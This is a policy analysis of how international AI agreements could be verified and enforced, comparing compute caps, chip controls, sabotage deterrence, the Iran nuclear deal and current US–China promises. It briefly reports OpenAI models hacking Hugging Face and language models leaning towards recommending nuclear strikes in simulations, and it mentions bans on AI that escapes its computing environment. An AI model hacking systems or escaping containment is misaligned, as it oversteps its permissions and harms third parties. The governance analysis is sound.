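Training caps do not limit what people do with models that already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act, a revoked American order and British plans all set thresholds for training compute but not for inference. This leaves a large gap, because a model can often do better by working through a problem many times. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts.

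To limit inference, inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model and confirm that each one ran with the required safeguards. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising solution is to keep the model in a few heavily guarded, closely monitored data centres. Developers would have to start before anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies and small models can run on a laptop.

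Inspectors inside a guarded data centre could re-run a sample of the model's answers, as they would re-run stretches of training. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing the necessary data would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. The main obstacle is that the data might include medical records or classified intelligence.

Ansari rates 20 methods for governing inference and finds that 15 already have some basis in commercial products, but that none is adequate against a government that runs the models itself and wants to break the rules. This limit matters most for a treaty, because a treaty has to restrain governments. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

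### Limits on algorithmic research

New algorithms can make a capped training run more productive, so some governments may want to restrict research on them. Inspectors would have little to measure because, as Baker and colleagues point out, algorithms take up very little physical space. Inspectors could detect a big experiment from the compute it used, but not an idea or a small test on a few chips.

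People would be the main source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Governments could monitor where these experts work, interview them and protect those who report violations. Scher and Thiergart think this could start within a year but warn that it raises serious privacy and sovereignty concerns. These measures would also be more reliable for finding out where researchers work than what they are thinking about, and research that makes models safer may look much like research that makes them more capable.

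### Human control of military decisions

A promise that a person will make every decision to use force is the hardest to check. Inspectors would need access to weapons and command systems, including their software and the records of who approved each attack. Few militaries would allow this, and even a thorough inspection would not prove that the software stayed the same afterwards. Compute records would not help much, because a small model may be enough for a narrow military task.

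Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as very limited today and expect it to remain limited after five years of serious effort. Governments could exchange descriptions of their procedures or discuss particular incidents, which might reassure a rival that already wanted to believe them. These exchanges would not give the rival evidence of a deliberate violation.

### Which rules could a narrow agreement include?

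Governments could start to check a narrow agreement within about a year if it registered chips, monitored chip factories, opened declared data centres to inspectors and limited the connections between chips in large clusters. Inspectors could check most of these rules on the same visits. Negotiators could also include a cap on training runs from the start if both sides let inspectors read code. Without that access, a cap would have to wait for the trusted data centre or for better hardware, and it would be easier to police at 10²⁷ FLOP than at 10²⁴.

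The biggest step is from counting chips to checking how operators use them. Once inspectors can establish which models, data and code a data centre used, they can check another rule about any of these with little more than another test. Baker and colleagues expect the same equipment to work for checking rules on safety tests, public disclosure and some military models. An agreement could therefore cover considerably more activity inside large data centres at modest extra cost, but extending it to laptops, researchers or weapons would cost more.

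Rules on small-scale use of models, algorithmic research and human control of weapons would rest mainly on trust, supported by information from intelligence agencies and the occasional whistleblower. Governments may still want to make such promises, but putting them in a separate pledge would be safer, so that a dispute over one promise could not end the rules that inspectors can check.

| Obligation | What inspectors would measure | Who would check, with what access | Still undeveloped | Outlook |
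|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips and their locations | Factory output, chip identities and locations | Inspectors in factories and data centres | Secure remote location checks; a full list of existing chips | Checkable within about a year |
| Declare data centres | Chips at declared sites; cooling and power at suspected ones | Inspectors on site; national satellites and intelligence | Reliable detection below about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Good for declared sites, weak for small hidden ones |
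| Stay under a training cap | Samples of declared runs; unexplained compute | Inspectors using a trusted data centre, or reading code | The trusted data centre, precise sensors, secure chips | About five years of serious effort, or sooner with access to code |
| Run agreed safety tests | Whether the tested and released models match | Inspectors or testers, through protected chips | Security against governments; tests that reveal all dangers | One to four years for authenticity, unknown for accuracy |
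| Limit how models run | Number of copies, safeguards, samples of use | Inspectors at a few guarded data centres | Any adequate method against an uncooperative government | Possible only where developers keep models contained |
| Limit algorithmic research | Where experts work; large experiments | Interviewers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Any direct measure of research | Mostly trust |
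| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Software and records of approval | Inspectors inside weapons and command systems | An inspection method that militaries would accept | Trust |

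## What could credibly follow a detected violation?

Other governments have to impose consequences for any violation that inspectors find. In Gan's model, they have 12 months at the start of a pause to discover a secret programme and respond to it. Those 12 months include any time they spend arguing, drafting penalties or waiting for the penalties to work.

More monitoring can make up for a slow response, up to a point. Suppose the response always takes three months, so a discovery is useful only in the first nine months. The monitoring rate that was just enough to deter a breakout, 0.0319 findings a month, then gives a 25 per cent chance of a timely discovery, but deterrence needs 32 per cent. The states could close the gap by paying for 0.0426 findings a month. If the response took longer than about five months, the necessary monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth to them.

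| Response | Who acts | Speed | Main cost to the punisher | In time for a 12-month window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Any state with its own programme | Order in a day, results in months | The dangers of a race | Yes for the leading state, doubtful for a follower |
| Cut off rented compute | States that control the data centres or their owners | Days, once a rule exists | Lost business, retaliation | Yes, but a secret project may not rent |
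| Stop selling chips | States that make chips and chip equipment | Weeks to months for the order, years for the full effect | Lost sales, retaliation | The order, but not most of the effect |
| Wider sanctions | Single states, coalitions or the UN | Weeks to years | Lost trade, retaliation | Seldom |
| Sabotage | Intelligence agencies | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation, escalation | Yes, if they can find the target |
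| Military force | Armed forces | Days | War | Yes, but hard to believe against a nuclear power |

### Resuming development

A state can restart its own programme without anyone's permission, and it can give the order at once if it has kept its chips and researchers together. Restarting adds to the danger of a race, and that danger can grow until a rival no longer believes the threat to restart.

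The threat to resume racing also works better for the United States than for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, from methods that American laboratories have already proved, and from what researchers publish or let slip. A secret American programme would offer much less to learn from. If China discovered one and restarted, it would have to close a gap closer to 13 or 14 months, plus whatever the Americans had gained in the meantime. The United States, restarting after a Chinese breakout, would usually begin with a lead. China therefore needs a penalty other than racing more than the United States does.

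### Chips, rented compute and wider trade

The American rule of November 2026 shows what a chip penalty might look like. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the compute that Chinese firms can rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals make up two-fifths of China's total compute.

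Refusing to sell new chips leaves the old ones running, but the owner of a rented chip can switch it off. If Chinese developers lost two-fifths of their compute this way, a project that would have taken six months using all of it would take ten. However, a government planning a prohibited training run would be unlikely to use servers that a foreign company operates. Cutting off rented compute would therefore mostly hurt China's ordinary AI business, and would punish a breakout without stopping it.

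There are early signs that such measures hurt quickly. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13 per cent in two weeks. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. Neither is strong evidence about a breakout, because share prices reflect investors' expectations and a few weeks is a short time to judge a training programme.

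Reaching the decision took much longer. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action for months while President Trump courted Xi Jinping and other advisers resisted. The administration issued the rule hours before Trump and Bessent left for talks in China, after the head of Nvidia had lost his job in a scandal over diverted chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Trump knew in autumn 2025 of the affair behind the scandal and chose not to act. Such a delay would use up most of a 12-month window. But China had not broken a treaty, and a penalty that governments had agreed on in advance might have come sooner.

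Wider sanctions cost the country imposing them more. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a complete economic break with China would cost the United States over $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. China can also retaliate. After it threatened to cut off rare-earth elements in 2025, Trump lowered tariffs and sought a truce, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. In the settlement, Washington withdrew a new rule that would have extended export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted firms. Chinese retaliation therefore affected the chip controls that an AI agreement would rely on.

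A penalty already in force can't deter anything further, but Washington could offer to relax the November rule if China kept an agreement and threaten to restore it after a breach. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the United States as choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls. A treaty would need Washington to enforce the controls strictly and also be willing to trade them away, which is difficult if Congress writes them into law.

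### Throttling as a way to win a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published in Lawfare, proposes using the threat of trade cuts to obtain an agreement in the first place. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal, meaning one that slows frontier development, if it leaves China permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to make the threat so that China has a reason to accept limits that bind both countries. American chips are the obvious export to restrict.

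In Gan's game, the threat of throttling China's supply might both persuade China to sign a deal and deter it from cheating. Suppose throttling would cut China's open-race payoff from 1.0 to 0.6. China's gain from signing would rise from 1.5 to 1.9, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 27 per cent. Both effects depend on Washington holding off while China complies. If Washington throttled supply in every case, all of China's payoffs would fall by the same amount and the required chance of detection would stay at 32 per cent. The threat therefore has to come with a believable promise to stop throttling if China complies.

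Beijing still has reasons to refuse. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would limit its progress just as its advantages emerge. The best-known American call for pacing, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, came with a demand for tighter export controls, and China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst interviewed in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A threat to slow that progress would probably strengthen the objection.

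China also has leverage through its rare earths, although Hindustan Times reports that analysts there privately admit the country's AI firms would suffer greatly without American chips. Each government can hurt the other, and the outcome of the 2025 trade war suggests that Washington may give way first.

Some Americans doubt that the United States needs a deal. ChinaTalk concludes that the country could slow down alone and probably keep its lead, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. But that argument is about who leads, and it is less reassuring to someone who fears that a dangerous system will come from whichever country keeps going. The proposal also requires a president who wants to slow down. After the September summit, Trump said that he wanted AI "exactly where it is", according to The Brussels Times.

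### Sabotage and military force

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would deter one another by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains the reasoning. Whoever alone controls superintelligence could dominate everyone else, so the great powers watch each other closely. A state that sees a rival getting near superintelligence would disable the project before the rival could use it. Since each side expects this, neither makes an open bid for dominance.

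The threat of sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation because the attack comes before the harm. A government that sabotaged an unfinished project might save its independence, whereas striking back after a nuclear war would save nothing. That makes the threat easier to believe than a costly trade embargo. Hendrycks and his co-authors still thought the arrangement would need upkeep, including clear ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities and some openness about what they do.

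*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. In its account, stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Its precedents are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's programmes. Their record is mixed. Germany was still far from a bomb, Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost around 2010, and North Korea built its weapons anyway. None of the three could easily retaliate in kind, whereas China and the United States could.

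Much of the criticism concerns how well governments can observe rivals' AI projects. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised American officials because its developers had relied more on better algorithms than on a visible mass of chips. An intelligence agency that missed such an advance would respond too late. It could also raise a false alarm, for example by treating China's purchase of chips for a national cloud service as preparation for a breakout. If progress came in sudden bursts, a frightened government might not wait for better evidence, and its rival, expecting this, would have reason to strike first. It is also hard to tell whether a rival is spying on a project to monitor it or to copy it.

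Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for RAND, an American research organisation, call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the pursuit of total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. It accepts that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expects norms to change as the stakes become clear. Until they do, a government would probably treat the sabotage of its data centre as an attack. Wildeford also rejects deterrence by sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it most plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

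An agreement would remove some of these problems. Under a compute cap, both sides would know which act might bring a response, and inspectors could show that a suspicious cluster was serving customers. But a register of data centres is also a list of targets, which gives a government another reason to refuse inspection. Saboteurs also can't attack a hidden site until somebody finds it, and the declared sites they could attack might be complying.

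### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Part of the response could be built into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers AI chips with a secure processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has run. Governments could use these chips only for reporting and leave it to other states to respond to violations. Or the chips could block forbidden training runs themselves, and accept new rules only after a group of governments had approved and signed them.

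Chips that block banned training would prevent any government from abandoning the agreement overnight, but they would also delay the response if one government secretly found a way around the restriction. After discovering the violation, the other governments would have to break the restriction on their own chips or get the rules changed, and the violator may be one of the governments that must approve the change. If the chips only reported training, the other governments could restart it the same day.

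The paper's model puts numbers on the difference. Complying is worth 1, while losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0. Cheating is then worth

U × (1 − p) × w,

where U is the value of winning, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to cheat wins. With the paper's example values of 1.5 for U and 10 per cent for p, the agreement is stable as long as w stays below 74 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick response to reporting chips would hold w at 60 per cent. Cheating would be worth 0.81, less than complying. If a hidden bypass on enforcing chips raised w to 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would fail.

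With reporting chips, all sides would hold large numbers of unlocked chips that could switch to forbidden work immediately, so one violation could set off an extremely fast race. Fear of such a race may discourage cheating. If the race raised the chance of catastrophe to 30 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.84 even with w at 80 per cent. The possibility of a race would also make a false alarm much more destructive.

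On balance, the paper expects reporting chips to be more stable, unless a short burst of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. In 2025 it considered such a case implausible, because reports would be nearly immediate and the violator would have to gain the advantage within hours. This conclusion depends on governments acting as fast as the chips report, and the history of the November rule gives little reason to expect that unless they have decided on a response beforehand.

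A milder penalty is to require each chip's licence to be renewed regularly, so that chips reported missing stop working. To prevent abuse, the paper suggests that a signature from any one of several major states could keep a chip running. A smuggler would then lose the use of the chips, but any of those states could sign for chips it had hidden.

### Who decides that a breach occurred

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) find in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria exist for when an AI incident should go beyond national handling. A compute agreement would have the same gap for suspected violations. A state might refuse one inspection, lose track of some chips or release a model without the agreed tests, and each could be a mistake or a sign of a secret programme. A government that waits for proof has less time to respond, but one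 that acts at once may punish a state that complied.

Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that governments agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or stop when those signs appear. Inspectors could measure some signs, such as a sudden rise in chip use. Others, such as development practices that reduce human visibility into AI systems, would need judgement, so governments would again argue over whether they had appeared.

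It also matters who decides whether a violation has occurred. If each state decides for itself, no other state can block the decision, but others may not trust evidence from its spies. A council that needs consensus, like the one in MIRI's draft, would give the accused state a veto if that state had a seat. The UN Security Council has the same problem, since the United States, China and Russia are permanent members with vetoes.

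### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, Iran and six powers agreed on a way round the veto. The deal mainly limited Iran's ability to make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and inspectors closely monitored its enrichment plants. The limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before.

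The procedures for handling a breach could be completed within that year. A dispute over access to a suspicious site could last 24 days at most, and five of the eight members of a joint commission could settle it, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. A dispute over compliance could take 35 days. A participant could then complain to the Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions relief in place. If it passed none, the old UN sanctions returned, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Run one after another, the three stages would take 89 days.

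The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. President Trump objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and that its limits would expire. The United States reimposed sanctions, and many foreign companies left Iran to protect their American business. Iran's only means of penalising this under the agreement was to stop complying. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile, then broke other limits one at a time, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

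In August 2020, the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany had that right but held back for years, partly because using it would have destroyed what remained of the deal and its inspections. They complained on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure expired. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned a month later, more than six years after Iran first broke one of the deal's limits.

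By then Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear programme and the United States had bombed three nuclear sites, both in June 2025. The strikes took days, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of its roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Russia and China called the restored sanctions invalid, and no voting rule can make a government enforce penalties it rejects.

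A compute agreement could copy the reversed vote, so that permission to buy chips lapsed 30 days after a complaint unless members voted to renew it. This would stop an accused power from protecting itself with a veto, but it would also let a single hostile member threaten everyone's supply, so negotiators would have to decide who may complain and on what evidence. It would not remove the reluctance that delayed the Europeans, which came from the size of the penalty. When Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water in 2016, the other parties had it ship the excess abroad, and nobody seriously considered ending the deal.

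### What a narrow agreement leaves to withdraw

Iran's breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal were easy to establish because the limits were numerical and Iran announced several of the breaches itself. An agreement with many loosely worded duties would give its members more room to dispute whether a state had violated it. Suppose a state kept six of ten duties, partly kept three and broke one. Its trading partners could call that a violation or a decent record, and those with the most to lose from sanctions would have a motive to be lenient. Under a single cap on training compute, proof of one run over the cap would be enough to establish a violation.

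If an agreement only pauses training, the only benefit a member can withdraw after a breach is the pause itself. A deal that also provided chips, shared safety research or access to a common data centre would give members something smaller to suspend. In the earlier example, a state gained only 0.07 by breaking the minor clause undetected. If it lost benefits worth 0.3 when caught, a 19 per cent chance of detection would deter it, and its partner would not have to give up the 1.5 that both sides gain from the pause.

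Negotiators can add benefits to an agreement without adding prohibitions, and they can let members suspend those benefits in stages after a violation. The Iran deal attached large benefits to a short list of duties, but the Europeans could restore either all of the UN sanctions or none.

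## How do existing and proposed AI agreements measure up?

By December 2026, governments had issued several broad declarations on AI and a few narrow promises. None of these provides for inspections or sets consequences for a breach. Strict agreements exist only as drafts, most of which are broad.

Besides MIRI's, the best-known drafts are *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table compares the main agreements and proposals on the same five properties.

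| Agreement or proposal | Scope | Membership | Depth | Verification | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations (from 2023) | Wide subject, no specific conduct | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley | None | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Safety frameworks; no models beyond a company's own risk limits | 16 companies at launch | Each company decides | Published frameworks | Reputation |
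| Council of Europe convention (2024, not in force) | Broad: AI that affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories, one ratification | Low for the EU | Reports by the parties | Negotiation |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | No conduct | All UN members | None | None | None |
| Human control of nuclear decisions (November 2024) | One decision | US, China | Little or none | None | None |
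| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No conduct | US, China | Low | None | None |
| Humans in major military operations (November 2026) | One kind of decision, undefined | US, China | Unclear | None | None |
| MIRI's draft | Broad: training, chips, exports, research | US and China first, then as many as possible | Very high | Inspectors, chip tracking, interviews, intelligence | Sanctions, up to disrupting a project |
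| *A Narrow Path* | Broad: several kinds of AI system, plus licences | Worldwide | Very high | Inspectors, chip registry, satellites | Shutdowns, prosecution, closing companies |
| Aguirre's limits | Fairly narrow: compute for training and running models | US and China, then others | High | Chip registry, proof of what chips ran | Hardware shut-offs, loss of licences |
| Pact on warning signs | Narrow: signs of approaching catastrophe | US, China | Depends on the signs | Left open | Agreed slowdown or pause |

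### Declarations, company promises and an unfinished treaty

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together. Their declaration covers a broad subject but requires no specific conduct, so no government can violate it. Later summits produced similar texts. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Even a text that imposes no duties can therefore be politically unacceptable to some governments.

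At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, made a more specific promise. They agreed to publish frameworks describing the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. On paper this goes deeper than anything governments have accepted, since it could require a company to stop developing a model. But each company chooses its own limits, tests its own models and can rewrite its framework. Like the states that Downs and colleagues describe, a company can build a good compliance record by promising only what it already meant to do.

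The Council of Europe's convention would be legally binding, but it has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and then takes effect after at least three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and no other ratification (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a Council member state, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from members. Even if all four came in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027.

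The convention also has almost no depth for the EU, its only ratifier. The EU told the other signatories that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Governments may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's main principles to them, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security, so it would do little to restrain a state that wanted a military advantage from AI.

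In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could still help a later agreement, because governments that trust the same evidence are more likely to agree on how dangerous one country breaking out alone would be.

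### Three promises between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (War on the Rocks, 2026). The agreement is very narrow, covering one decision by two governments. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing. Neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and each would probably keep the promise even if the other did not. Under the payoffs described earlier, this is harmony, so the agreement needs no inspectors. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that either government would keep a promise that required it to give something up.

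The promise does not cover AI that influences a human's decision, so a president who launched missiles because of a false AI-generated intelligence report would not have broken it. War on the Rocks cites research in which some large language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards recommending nuclear weapons in simulated crises. It also reports that false intelligence generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026.

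The September 2026 agreement came out of a meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published what they had agreed. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), they set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese wording, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI".

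Official texts from the two sides rarely match this closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. But the passages both governments published do not define an incident or require either government to report one, however serious.

The scope of the November 2026 promise on military AI is less clear, because Bessent described it in two ways to CNBC after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might cover only the order to attack.

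The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military operations. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance and have yet to decide which operations count as major. Without an agreed text, either side could break Bessent's version of the promise and truthfully deny having made it.

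Breaking this promise may also be more tempting than breaking the nuclear one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Waiting for a human to approve each step would reduce that speed. If officers under pressure came to rely on the machine's recommendations, as Liao warned could happen without clear limits, a human would be involved in every decision without really making it.

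Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

These agreements between Washington and Beijing are all narrow, and none provides for verification or consequences for violations. Such an agreement will hold where neither side much wants to break it, as with nuclear decisions, but even a narrow one gives a side that does want to break it no reason to comply. Nobody has arranged inspections, though the agreements' narrowness would make them easier to arrange.

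### What a hotline can do

War on the Rocks argues that the September agreement is not arms control and is better judged as a confidence-building measure. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental conflict without changing the balance of power.

The United States and the Soviet Union built up such measures over decades. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. In 1987 they agreed to open centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

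Under Gan's payoffs, a hotline could help a stricter agreement hold. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance that a complying state would be mistaken for a cheat made an agreement fail. If calls between the two governments cleared up half of these false alarms, complying would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.2. The monitoring needed would fall from 0.0505 to 0.0407 findings a month, and the most that states would pay for would rise from 0.0444 to 0.05, so the agreement would hold.

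This benefit depends on having an agreement to protect, and on each government believing what the other tells it. A government running a secret project could use the channel to explain away whatever its rival had noticed. The calls would be much more useful if inspectors could check the explanation.

AI incidents may also start at companies. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese company, a quick call from Washington might have convinced Beijing that the American government had not ordered the attack. But Washington would first have had to learn the facts from OpenAI, and the channel with China does not require companies to report them.

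Governments can also drop these measures easily. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks also argues that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. It argues that they probably don't deter aggression but have some value as early warning, because a state that departs from an established routine attracts attention.

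Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter *Sinocism*, proposed a fuller version in September 2026, drafted with help from an AI model. Bessent and He would lead a permanent dialogue that met four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, and technical groups would work between meetings. Bishop wants to limit it to risks that threaten both countries and that neither can handle alone. His list is still broad, ranging from nuclear command and engineered pathogens to financial stability, unemployment and fraud, because a forum can discuss many subjects without adding any duty to inspect. Bishop doubts that the politics will allow it.

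### Why leaders sign weak treaties

One theory in political economy attributes weak treaties to politicians' interest in re-election. As an invented example, suppose the incumbent's party would lose 1 unit of utility by keeping a treaty, the challenger's party would lose 3, and most voters want the country to keep it. Both parties would comply if the penalty for breaking the treaty were 4, and neither would if there were no penalty. Either way, voters would have no reason to prefer one candidate over the other on this issue.

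With a penalty of 2, the incumbent would comply and the challenger would not, so voters who care about the treaty have a reason to re-elect the incumbent. The incumbent therefore gains from negotiating a penalty too small to bind a successor. The theory also predicts that such leaders will promise too much and rely more on technology than on sanctions to secure compliance.

The theory fits the current American–Chinese promises badly. Xi does not face competitive elections, the American constitution bars Trump from a third term, and the promises carry no penalty. The theory applies better to a future training cap. If an American president signed one with light penalties and the opposing party campaigned against it, China would have to plan for a possible American breakout at each presidential election. China's leaders might then prefer to keep some chips or researchers in reserve, which would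 make the cap harder to verify. A penalty large enough to bind a president of either party would remove this problem, but according to the theory, the president who negotiates the treaty may not want one.

### What the drafts would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would not require permission. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers could not legally repeat either run.

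Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would make the ban on runs that large hard to evade. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so inspectors would struggle to tell whether small groups were carrying out runs that needed approval.

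The draft's most unusual clause restricts research. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, and ordinary consumer computers could eventually train dangerous models. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. MIRI would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or could defeat the agreement's verification. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in permitted training runs.

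MIRI's draft agreement is broad, covering research as well as chips, because its designers expect developers to get around a narrow one. But research is among the hardest activities to verify. MIRI relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and on there being few people with the necessary skills to monitor. It estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. If the coalition punished violations of the research rules as severely as violations of the chip rules, a dispute over what a researcher was working on could threaten the parts of the agreement that inspectors can verify.

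*A Narrow Path*, despite its name, proposes a broad agreement, with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems. During that time, governments would ban AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape from its computing environment, and require developers to keep their systems bounded and predictable. Companies would need licences for models above a certain size. National regulators could stop a training run, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and sell its assets. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan includes inspectors, a registry of chip locations, and satellites to find hidden sites. It lacks export controls and a system for tracking new chips from the factory, which are among the most practical measures.

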